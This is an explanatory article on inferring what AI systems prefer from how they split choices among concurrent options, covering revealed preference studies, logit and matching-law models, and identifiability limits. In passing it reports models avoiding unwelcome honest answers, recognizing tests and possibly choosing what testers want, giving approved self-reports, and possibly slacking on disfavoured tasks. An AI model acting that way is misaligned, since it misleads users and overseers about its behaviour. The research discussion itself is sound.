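# Inferring what an AI system prefers from how it divides its choices among options

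## What it means to read a preference from choices

Researchers can study what an AI system prefers by watching what it picks when several options are available at once. They record how often it takes each option, how long it stays with one and when it switches to another. They don't need access to the system's inner workings. Psychologists developed the method for animals, which cannot report what they like. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

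Suppose a researcher shows a language model two tasks, A and B, and tells it to pick one and do it. She repeats this 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and the model picks A 70 times. Luck is a poor explanation, because a system that chose by tossing a fair coin would pick A 70 or more times in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 choices. Something makes the model more likely to pick A, but the count alone isn't enough to tell why. The model may tend to choose that kind of task wherever it appears, or it may have picked A because A came first in the prompt.

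### Preference as a disposition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". For a machine, "evaluation" may already assume too much. The philosopher Guala, in a work also titled *Preferences*, offers a notion that assumes less. He treats preferences as dispositions, where a system has a disposition to do something in certain circumstances if its causal make-up leads it to do that thing when those circumstances occur. People knew that salt has a disposition to dissolve in water long before they knew about ions. Quite different mechanisms can also produce the same disposition. In Guala's example, a man who once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza refuses the next one from a gut reaction, the one after that on reflection, and a third out of habit. Guala says it is correct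 to attribute to him a preference for not eating the pizza on all three occasions.

A preference here means a stable disposition to choose one kind of option over another, and does not imply feeling or consciousness. If a system chooses one task over another in 70 of 100 trials that all use the same wording, the result is evidence only about that pair of tasks and that wording. To conclude that the system prefers, say, creative to repetitive work, a researcher needs to find the same tendency across many tasks of each kind.

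A preference is better understood as a disposition behind choices than as the choices themselves. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed something close to the second view in 1938, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. Guala gives the main reason, which is that choices also depend on beliefs. In his example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Pizza Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Similarly, a model may choose task A only because the prompt suggests that A is urgent, even if it prefers another task.

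### Revealed and stated preference

A stated preference is what a system says it prefers, or what it picks in a hypothetical question. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices whose consequences the chooser then faces. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) built their tests of 20 language models around this difference. The model writes A or B on the first line of its answer and must then do the task it chose. They compare the design to economics experiments that give participants a reason to choose what they truly prefer. Economists usually offer money, whereas the stake here is the task itself. It remains open whether having to sort a page of words is a consequence for a model in the way a payment is for a person, but the choice does determine what the model does next.

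Other researchers use "revealed" more loosely. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) told models that they controlled a trolley heading for five people and classed the answers as revealed preferences; Wang and colleagues object that no model faced that choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also applies the term to choices in contextualized scenarios, and Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply it to a single output token (a word or part of a word). By the stricter definition, even a vivid scenario yields a stated preference if the model only reads about it.

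A model's general description of itself can be a poor guide to its particular choices, even when those choices are also hypothetical. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' self-ratings on survey statements with their responses to situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask for a course of action. Within individual models the relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour. Because the tests only describe situations, they don't measure the gap between what a model says and what it chooses when its choices have consequences, but the results make it risky to assume that this gap is small.

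### Why use behaviour alone

One reason to infer preferences from choices is that outsiders cannot inspect most commercial models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used simple statistical readouts of internal activity, but they needed two models with public weights to do so. They also needed choices first, because they trained the readouts to predict scores computed from the models' picks between pairs of tasks.

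Studying behaviour also lets researchers compare models with different internal designs. Wang and colleagues put the same pairs of options to models from ten providers, for about 800 dollars in total.

Asking a model about its preferences is also a problem, because developers train models on how to talk about themselves. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) looked for models to fill in a wellbeing questionnaire, but most of the commercial models they tried declined, in up to 80 to 100 per cent of attempts. They attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. If training rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, they argue, its denial is no evidence that it lacks them, and the same problem applies to a model trained always to affirm that it suffers. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*,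 a commentary on a recent Anthropic model, concludes that the model appears to have learned to give approved answers in self-reports. Anthropic itself reported in June 2026 that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly asked for checks of its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, though that request is also a self-report.

Training shapes an AI system's choices as much as its words, so studying choices does not avoid the effects of training. It may lead a system to deny falsely that it has preferences, but a system trained to favour creative tasks does tend to pick them, and that tendency is a preference in the dispositional sense. The inference would fail if the tendency appeared only during testing.

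### Two senses of "learned"

When people say that a model has "learned" to prefer something, they can mean two things. Training may have fixed the preference in the weights, so that the model brings it to every conversation, or the model may have acquired it within a session from the payoffs it received there. Suppose a model can press either of two unlabelled buttons, and the left one yields points more often. After thirty presses, the model may heavily favour the left button. In an ordinary deployment, its weights have not changed, but the record of past presses is now part of the text it responds to. A new conversation starts without that record.

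Restarting the conversation gives the experimenter a crude but useful check on whether a lean toward one option comes from earlier payoffs. A lean that appears on the first choice of a fresh conversation cannot come from payoffs in that conversation, while one that builds up over a session and disappears at the restart probably does.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting its weights in response to reward) may keep updating those weights while it acts, so the two kinds of learning become mixed. A prompt can also supply a preference. When Gilg and colleagues added lines such as "you adore cheese" to their prompts, the models' choices among tasks shifted accordingly. Neither payoffs nor new training produced that shift, and an experimenter who overlooked the added line would attribute the shift to the weights.

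### Three kinds of allocation, and switching

Options are concurrent when they are available at the same time and choosing one means giving up the others. Allocation is the share of choices each option receives. The 70:30 split above is an allocation across independent, fresh conversations. Most forced-choice experiments on language models, in which the model must pick one of the options shown, collect this kind of data.

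A share measured within one continuing session differs from a share of independent choices, because each choice in the session can depend on everything before it. Tagliabue and Dung placed Claude models in a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters each and let them move about and read. One room held letters on topics the model had said it would like to discuss when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 54.7 per cent of its letters from that room, compared with the 25 per cent expected from an even spread. The share was as high as 77 per cent in some sessions and nearer 30 to 35 per cent in others. Because the choices within a session may be related, ten sessions of about 17 letters each provide much less evidence than 170 independent choices.

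Shares of time or budget need not agree with counts. In a version of the same experiment with entrance fees, the room of preferred topics cost 20 coins and a room of hostile letters cost 2. An agent that entered both rooms equally often would split its visits 50:50 and its spending about 91:9. Time can also diverge from counts. Claude Opus 4 spent a large part of its sessions pausing in rooms or in the hallway without reading anything, and a count of letters leaves out that time.

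Switching means leaving one option for another within a session. How often and when an agent switches can distinguish sessions with the same allocation. A session of 100 choices split 70:30 might consist of 70 visits to A followed by 30 to B, with a single switch, or of short alternating runs with dozens of switches. The first looks like an agent that finished with A or grew attached to B, and the second like one that keeps sampling both. If each choice is made in a fresh conversation, there is no switching to measure, because the model has no record of earlier trials and the order of the results reflects only the order in which the researcher ran them.

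### What a share over fresh conversations measures

If the weights and the prompt stay the same, the model has the same probability of choosing a given option in every new conversation, so differing choices do not show it changing its mind. Running more conversations gives a more precise estimate of that probability. For example, choosing an option in 70 of 100 conversations is compatible with a probability anywhere from about 60 to 79 per cent.

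The probability depends on a setting called the sampling temperature. Before writing a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If the model answers at once and only the letters A and B are in play, with scores z_A and z_B and temperature T, then

odds of A against B = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

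At temperature 1, a 70:30 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the scores. With the same model and prompt, that gap yields A about 84 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 60 per cent at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so a hundred repetitions provide roughly as much information as one, and the split is 100:0 whether the gap is small or large.

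A reported share therefore means little without the sampling temperature. Wang and colleagues ran all their models at 1.0, as did Tagliabue and Dung in the room experiment. A researcher who has access to the probabilities does not need to sample choices. *Social Priors* (2026), which reuses the forced choice of Wang and colleagues, takes the probabilities of the two letters directly, and Buchanan and Foster use the gap between the logits. Neither method applies neatly to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because temperature then affects every step of the reasoning and no single logit gap determines the choice.

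If an AI system chooses an option 70 per cent of the time, that share does not have one obvious meaning as a measure of how much the system likes the option. *Mind the Gap* points out that a forced choice between two options collapses strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome.

### Rival explanations of a 70:30 split

Even when the split is reliable and the sampling temperature is known, the model may choose A more often for reasons other than a preference for A itself. A may earn more points, or the same credit for less work. Animal researchers use an equation called the generalized matching law to separate the effect of rewards from a bias towards the option itself. A may also have appeared in a position in the prompt that the model favours. In a continuing session, the model may be repeating its previous choice out of something like habit, regardless of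 what that choice yielded. The wording may also affect the choice, since Wang and colleagues found that models favour well-written questions over badly written ones.

A lean in the choices may also belong to a persona, the character the model is enacting. When Gilg and colleagues prompted a model to play an evil persona, its scores for tasks had a weak negative correlation with those of the default assistant (r = −0.15). Whether this is a rival explanation depends on the question, since someone who wants to know how the assistant will behave in deployment is already asking about a persona.

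Finally, the model may pick whatever the prompt suggests the user or tester wants. *Social Priors* offers a way to probe this by presenting the same task in several frames that differ only in who benefits, from a user who needs the result to a case in which nobody will read it. Wang and colleagues concede that models often recognize tests and that this could have influenced their results. They reply that few of their pairs have an obviously right answer and that the model has to do the work either way. The first point is stronger, because having to do the work gives a model no reason to stop choosing what it thinks the tester wants.

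### Why the answer matters

A deployed model with preferences over tasks may steer conversations towards the ones it favours or put less effort into the rest. However, a preference shown in choices does not necessarily affect effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) promised models outcomes that the models had ranked highly in return for good work. The work was no better than when the models were promised disliked outcomes or nothing, although direct exhortation did change its quality. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that preferences inferred from targeted tests did not consistently account for how models played strategic games.

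Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, so it is partly concerned with AI preferences that conflict with what people want. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome, a preference few users would endorse. Incoherent preferences bring a different risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps, she has her original stamp and 30 cents less. An AI agent that handles money and has cyclic preferences like these could be exploited in the same way.

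The welfare question depends on the most assumptions. If language models can fare well or badly at all, how well their preferences are satisfied is a plausible measure of how they fare, and Tagliabue and Dung designed their rooms with that in mind. They also accept that some conceptions of preference require consciousness or a particular internal structure, and that under these, their results are not strong evidence that the models have preferences.

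## What choices can and cannot identify in theory

Researchers need a theory of how values produce choices to infer from a 70:30 split how much more a model values task A. The standard theory is the random utility model, which economists developed for human decisions and several studies of language models have borrowed. In this theory, each option has a fixed value, or utility, written u. At every choice, a random amount is added to each utility, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. The chooser therefore sometimes picks the less valued option, and does so more often when the two utilities are close.

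The exact probability depends on how the random amounts vary. The most common assumption is that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / s))

Here s is the noise scale, which sets how large the random amounts typically are. If the two utilities are equal, the system has a 50 per cent chance of choosing each option. With s at 1, its chance of choosing the option with the higher utility is 73 per cent when the utilities differ by 1, 88 per cent when they differ by 2 and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. Economists call this version the logit model. The Bradley-Terry model, which turns many pairwise choices into one score per option, is the same equation with s fixed at 1.

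### Strength and noise

The choice probability depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise scale, s. A gap of 2 with s = 1 and a gap of 1 with s = 0.5 both give a probability of 88 per cent. A researcher who observes 88 per cent therefore cannot tell a strong preference with noisy choices from a weaker preference with less noisy ones, and more trials in the same setting don't help. Suppose one model picks creative over repetitive tasks 88 per cent of the time and another does so 73 per cent of the time. The first model's preference may be twice as strong, or the preferences may be equally strong and the second model's choices twice as noisy.

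Some comparisons are still possible despite this problem. If the noise is the same for every pair of tasks that a single model faces, then 88 per cent on one pair and 73 per cent on another mean that the first gap is twice the second. A researcher can also measure a gap against something else the model values, such as points, by adding points to option B until the model picks A and B equally often. The value of the added points then equals A's original advantage over B, because equal totals give 50 per cent whatever s is. This gives an exchange rate between A and points, but does not show how much the model values points.

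*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a proof that the usual way of sampling a token from a language model is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as the utilities and the temperature as the noise scale. The scale problem remains even though the experimenter sets the temperature. Buchanan and Foster treat each logit as an underlying value multiplied by an unknown factor κ, plus a constant shared by all options in the prompt, so the choice probabilities depend on κ divided by the temperature. To compare gaps across menus, they assume that κ stays the same from prompt to prompt, but there is no comparable reason to assume that two different models share the same κ.

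The logit model also predicts that adding a third option will not change the odds of choosing A over B, because those odds depend only on the utilities of A and B. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve AI models that chose between financial assets. Adding an asset that was strictly worse than one already on the menu sometimes changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. Because the rankings were fairly stable even when these strengths changed, a ranking inferred from one menu is more likely to hold on another than the estimated size of a utility gap.

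Without noise, as at a sampling temperature of 0, choices carry no information about how strong a preference is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this: with unlimited data, comparisons with logit noise constrain values more tightly than noiseless comparisons do. Their proof assumes the noise scale is known, and they stress that the result depends on the precise form of the noise. If a model's errors follow some other pattern, the inferred strengths will be wrong even if the ranking is right.

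### Beliefs and values

Even a researcher who knew the noise scale exactly could misread preferences from choices, because choices also depend on beliefs, as they did for Guala's two diners. The resulting error can be large, as a medical example shows.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Let p be the probability of illness on which it acts, c_FN the cost of missing a case (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and not treating has an expected cost of p × c_FN. An agent that minimizes expected cost therefore treats when

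c_FN / c_FP > (1 − p) / p

If the agent treats a patient who it believes has a 20 per cent chance of being ill, it must weigh a missed case more than 4 times as heavily as a false alarm. If it believes the chance is 50 per cent, it need only weigh a missed case more heavily than a false alarm. An observer who sees the treatment but is wrong about the agent's belief will misjudge its values, and seeing the same decision repeatedly won't correct the mistake.

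### Asking for the beliefs separately

The obvious remedy is to measure beliefs as well as choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. The models read short descriptions of patients and judged whether each had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or, for crying infants, colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from public patient data, and the paediatric fever and colic cases came from probability models that clinicians had specified.

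Yamin and colleagues prompted the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt with the same evidence, they asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The possible actions were to diagnose illness, diagnose no illness, or defer, with expected costs of (1 − p) × c_FP, p × c_FN and c_defer, respectively. They used the probability from the first prompt as p and found the three costs that made the observed decisions most probable under a logit model. Because of the scale problem, they fixed the noise at 1 and interpreted only the ratios between the costs.

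They then scored consistency, the percentage of cases where the model's decision had the lowest expected loss given its stated probability and the fitted losses. They repeated the scoring with losses the model gave when asked directly, once for the condition in general and once for the particular patient. In further runs, they either added a probability to the decision prompt (the model's own earlier estimate or a reference value from the data) or told the model which losses to use.

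| Consistency, per cent | GPT-5 Minimal | GPT-5 High | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, fitted costs | 82.2 | 74.6 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| Costs the model stated in general | 24.2 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 41.2 |
| Costs the model stated for the patient | 28.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 32.4 |
| Own probability added to the prompt | 86.9 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Reference probability added | 89.8 | 99.2 | 90.6 | 98.8 |
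| Costs given in the prompt | 77.4 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 |

With the plain prompt, fitted costs account for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the decisions. That supports the claim that the models behave partly as if they were weighing costs, but a model can also score highly by almost always deferring, as Yamin and colleagues report the models did in some settings. An agent that always defers is consistent with any set of costs in which the cost of deferring is low enough. It can therefore score close to 100 while its choices reveal almost nothing about how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. This may be what happened with GPT-5 Minimal, which scored 98.6 per cent on the diabetes task even though the costs it stated matched none of its decisions.

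The stated costs do much worse than the fitted ones, except for Llama, where the patient-specific costs come within a point. Part of this gap is built in, because the fitted costs were chosen to match the decisions. All four models gave a missed case more weight, relative to a false alarm, in their stated costs than in their decisions. The models were asked what the relative costs "should be", so a model could have answered correctly about good medical practice while deciding by a different standard. The result shows that a model's stated costs are a poor guide to its decisions, but not that it misreports its own goals.

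Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their implied ratios towards the target, but some ratios stopped short or overshot, and some moved the wrong way. Ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 High, in 25 per cent for GPT-5 Minimal, and most often for DeepSeek-R1.

A harder test is whether the split into beliefs and costs predicts the effect of a prompt that changes only one of them. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model's losses would fall if it adopted the prescribed costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions correlated with the actual reductions at r = 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs implied by the decisions after prompting, but that figure measures how well the logit model describes those decisions, not how well it forecasts them.

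The same exercise failed for beliefs. The researchers predicted how much a model would gain from replacing its probabilities with the reference ones. When they held the model's costs fixed, the predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual gains (r = −0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they also let the fitted costs change. Even copying a model's own estimate into the decision prompt made the model more decisive and raised its implied cost of deferring. If the estimate had acted purely as a belief, repeating it should have made no difference. Stating a probability in the prompt to fix a model's belief therefore doesn't keep its values constant.

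The method also depends on whether the model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the beliefs by about 10 per cent on average, and the median cost ratios under the plain prompt moved by at most 2.5 per cent. Averaging five reports of each belief moved the ratios by less than 2 per cent. These checks deal well with random error, but not with a consistent distortion. If a model reports 20 per cent whenever it acts as though the chance were 50 per cent, every estimate will have the same fourfold error as in the treatment example. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the decisions contain information about the patient that the reported probability leaves out. A consistent distortion could pass that test too, because the decisions would still depend only on the reported number.

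The patients were also hypothetical and the answers had no consequences, so by the stricter definition these are stated preferences. The design would also work for choices that do have consequences. A researcher who offers a model two tasks could separately ask it to estimate its chance of completing each, and use the estimates to distinguish disliking a task from expecting to fail at it.

### Many rewards for one pattern of behaviour

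Most choices an agent makes also affect which choices it faces next. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study this harder case by trying to recover a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step an agent can take, from a record of the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central difficulty, which is that even if the agent acts optimally, its behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because all behaviour is then equally good. They proposed picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a definite answer, but the researcher chooses the selection rule rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

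Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves even with unlimited observations, a problem they call partial identifiability. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour shows which actions are best in each situation but not by how much. If it chooses with logit noise of a known scale, its behaviour shows much more, but two ambiguities remain.

Choices can leave it unclear where along a path the reward falls. Imagine an agent that can enter a room and read a letter there, and that values a reward one step later at 90 per cent of the same reward now. On one account, entering is worth 0 and reading is worth 10, for a total value of 9 at the door. On another, entering is worth 4.5, reading is worth 5, and leaving without reading is worth −5. The total for entering and reading is again 9, and the total for entering and leaving is 0 on both accounts. The agent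 behaves the same way on either account, so an observer cannot tell from its choices whether it values only the letter or partly the room. More generally, behaviour stays the same when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount (0.9 here) and Φ can be almost any function of the state. This is called potential shaping.

The other ambiguity arises when an option's outcome is random. If pressing a button leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y half the time, an agent that values X at 10 and Y at 0 presses it exactly as often as one that values both at 5. An observer can infer the average value of the gamble from these choices, but not the separate values of X and Y.

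Whether this matters depends on how a researcher wants to use the result. The average is enough to predict how often the agent will press the same button, but only if the odds stay the same. If the button leads to X nine times in ten, it is worth 9 to the first agent and still 5 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different consequences in the setting where a researcher infers a reward function and the setting where she applies it, the inferred function can be essentially unconstrained in the new setting. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action, which is a natural assumption for an agent that cares about what it gets. Preferences inferred from an AI system's choices in a laboratory task may therefore predict little about deployment if actions have different effects there, even when the fit in the laboratory is perfect.

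The button example also suggests a solution, which is to change the odds deliberately and observe the agent again. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents that choose with this kind of noise, observing behavior under the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. The guarantee requires the reward to stay the same throughout, which is a substantial assumption for a language model. A new environment means a new prompt, and Yamin and colleagues found that a single added line can change the implied costs.

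### Values and errors

All of these results assume that the researcher knows how the agent turns values into actions, whether optimally or with a known kind of noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. In their model, the observer sees only the agent's behaviour, which is produced by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes.

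A model that always picks creative tasks over repetitive ones may value creative tasks and choose well. It may also value nothing and follow a fixed routine that happens to select creative tasks. It may value only taking the exact action it takes at each moment. Or it may value repetitive tasks and choose the worse option every time. All four accounts fit every choice. In general, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Observing the model in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can specify what it does in those environments too.

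Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not reveal what an agent wants. They measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a reward and a planner, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program that reproduces the behaviour, it takes only a few more symbols to write "ignore the reward and run this program". No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself, so a pair in which the agent values nothing is nearly as simple as possible. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few more symbols. The explanation that an agent wants something is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

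Those two steps have proofs, given a reasonable programming language. A third step claims that the account most people would consider sensible is much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for this step as mostly qualitative. They point out that a sensible account must specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, which suggests that the behaviour itself doesn't show whether it is irrational.

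This step is open to a serious objection. It requires the sensible account to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, and it may not be. If an agent produces its actions by holding values and pursuing them imperfectly, the shortest program for its behaviour may work in the same way. The absurd accounts would then need extra instructions on top of that program, making them slightly longer. The argument also seems to count against using simplicity to choose between theories in physics, which physicists still do. One could split physics into laws and initial conditions in equally absurd ways, for instance with a law that lists everything that ever happens.

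The comparison with physics is limited because rival physical laws usually predict different results for some experiment that nobody has yet run, whereas an agent and its mirror image would make the same choice in every possible case. They differ only in what would count as helping the agent, which its choices cannot reveal. The objection therefore weakens the claim that simplicity favours absurd accounts, but it does not show that simplicity can distinguish an agent from its mirror image. The sensible account may be a few symbols shorter, but that is weak evidence that a system wants something rather than its opposite.

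How serious this problem is depends on what the researcher is trying to infer. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the model in the example prefers creative tasks on all four accounts, because on all four it would keep choosing them, and that is enough to predict what it will do. The argument casts doubt on inferring what a system values, or what would be good for it, from what it tends to choose. Research on AI welfare needs that inference.

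### Assumptions and varied conditions

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that preferences can be inferred from enough data and a small set of what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what a reasonable agent looks like. People must share such assumptions, because they judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. The logit model is one such assumption. Under it, errors are random and become rarer as the stakes grow. This excludes the mirror-image agent, which errs every time and most reliably when the difference is largest.

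The logit assumption can mislead when errors are systematic. Suppose an AI system favours whichever option comes first in the prompt, and A always comes first. A researcher who fits the simple logit model will count this position bias as part of A's value. If the system has a known preference, such as one a developer trained into it, she can check whether her method recovers it. Otherwise she has to change the conditions so that the rival explanations predict different choices.

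Reversing the order is the simplest case. Suppose the AI system picks A 88 per cent of the time when A comes first and 50 per cent of the time when it comes second. In the logit model, these shares correspond to gaps between the options of 2 and 0, in units of the noise. If position adds a fixed amount to whichever option comes first, A's own advantage is the average of the two gaps, 1, and the advantage of coming first is also 1. A researcher who had tested only one order would have reported a preference twice as strong as the real one or no preference, depending on the order. This calculation assumes that position has the same effect whatever the options are, which the researcher can test on other pairs.

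Varying what the agent knows can separate beliefs from values in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, and he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Her call fits both goals, though they are opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could in practice tell the goals apart by watching Alice when she knows what Bob holds. Knowing that her hand wins, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted Bob to win.

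The inference still assumes that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows. Without that assumption, she might want to lose and win by mistake, even when she can see Bob's cards. But mistakes normally have causes, such as missing information or a problem that is too hard, and they become less common when an experimenter removes those causes. If Alice wanted to lose, she would have to keep making the same mistake however easy the decision became, and be as good at finding the winning move as someone who wanted to win.

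## Animal experiments with concurrent options

Animal researchers were separating preferences from other influences on choice decades before anyone tried it with a language model. Their main difficulty was that an animal's choice between two foods depends on how often each food arrives as well as on which one it likes more. They found that the rate of food delivery affects choice in a fairly regular way, so they could subtract that effect and look for signs of a preference in what remained.

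### Interval schedules and Herrnstein's pigeons

Most of these experiments use interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available after some time and stays available until the animal next chooses that option. On a variable-interval schedule, the time varies around an average that the researcher sets, so the animal cannot learn exactly when to return. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends instead on how many responses the animal makes, for example one reward for every 30 presses on average.

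Interval schedules give an animal a reason to use both options. Suppose food becomes available about every two minutes at one key and every ten minutes at another. If a pigeon pecks only the better key, the food at the other key goes uncollected, and the longer the pigeon stays away, the more likely a single peck there is to produce food. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* points out that it is therefore sensible to choose even a much poorer option occasionally.

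The best-known experiment of this kind is in Herrnstein's 1961 paper, *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*. Herrnstein put three hungry pigeons, one at a time, in a chamber with two keys 4.5 inches apart, the left one red and the right one white. A successful peck gave the bird four seconds of access to grain. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, and together the keys offered food about 40 times an hour. Herrnstein kept this total constant and changed only the split between the keys, which was about 20 to 20, 27 to 13, 33 to 7, or all the food on one key. The birds spent 16 to 45 sessions of about 90 minutes on each arrangement, and Herrnstein used data from only the last five, after their behaviour had had time to settle.

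The share of pecks on each key came close to the share of food that the bird had received from it. A key that yielded two-thirds of the food got roughly two-thirds of the pecks. The largest discrepancy was about 8 per cent, and the discrepancies showed no regular pattern. Researchers call this relation matching:

B1 / (B1 + B2) = R1 / (R1 + R2)

B1 and B2 are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R1 and R2 are the numbers of payoffs received from them.

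The result depended on a delay after each switch between keys. For most of the experiment, no peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched, and switching again within that time restarted the delay. Herrnstein needed this delay because interval schedules reward switching itself. While a bird pecks the left key, food may become available on the right, so the first peck after a switch often produces food if there is no delay. A bird that learns this may switch constantly, which pushes its pecks towards an even split. When two of the birds worked without the delay, they gave the left key only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks, although it yielded about 66 per cent of the food.

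Without the delay, the birds also switched far more often, and they no longer switched less when one key yielded much more food than the other. A 50:50 allocation with constant switching may therefore occur because switching is rewarded, rather than because the bird is indifferent between the keys. The delay may also have made the match look better than it would otherwise have been. Herrnstein suggested that a longer delay could make birds favour the better key by more than its share of the food.

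### The generalized matching law

Strict matching leaves no room for preference, because it predicts choices from payoff rates alone. In 1974, Baum introduced a more flexible version with two extra parameters, which Baum and Grace (2020), in *Matching theory and induction explain operant performance*, still use as their starting point. For two options, this generalized matching law is

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b

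B1 and B2 are the numbers of choices of each option, or the time spent on each. R1 and R2 are the payoffs the animal received, which can differ from what the schedules offered. The exponent a is sensitivity, or how strongly the choice ratio follows the payoff ratio. The constant b is matching bias, a lean towards option 1 (if b is above 1) or option 2 (if below 1) that payoff rates do not explain. Without logarithms, the equation is B1/B2 = b × (R1/R2)^a. It reduces to Herrnstein's result when a and b are both 1.

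Sensitivity is usually a little below 1. Sealey, Sumpter and colleagues report in *Concurrent Second-Order Schedules* that it has typically been between 0.7 and 1.0 when researchers count responses, and slightly higher, but rarely much above 1, when they measure time. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical value of about 0.8 for animals and reports that the equation usually accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variation in their choices. At a sensitivity of 0.8, an option that delivers rewards four times as often as another gets about three times as many choices.

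The equation can fit much worse in other kinds of task. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* applied it to rats on a gambling task, where it accounted for only 39 per cent of the variation among uninjured rats. Some of those rats favoured the riskier option, and others were indifferent to the payoff rates. A value of b estimated from data like these would mean little.

The equation separates preference from payoffs. Suppose, for example, that an animal has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a matching bias of 2 in favour of X, and a researcher tests it at three payoff ratios.

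| Payoffs received, X to Y | Choices, X to Y | Share of choices for X |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 2 × 4^0.8 = 6.06 | 86% |
| 1:1 | 2 × 1^0.8 = 2 | 67% |
| 1:4 | 2 × 0.25^0.8 = 0.66 | 40% |

The three conditions together show that the animal prefers X. The last condition alone could suggest a preference for Y, because the animal chose Y 60 per cent of the time, but Y produced rewards four times as often as X in that condition. In base-10 logarithms, the payoff ratios are 0.60, 0 and −0.60, and the choice ratios are 0.78, 0.30 and −0.18. These points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.8, so a is 0.8. Where the payoffs are equal, the line's height is 0.30, the logarithm of 2, so b is 2. Real data scatter around the line, but Sealey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that three payoff ratios are enough for a satisfactory estimate of bias.

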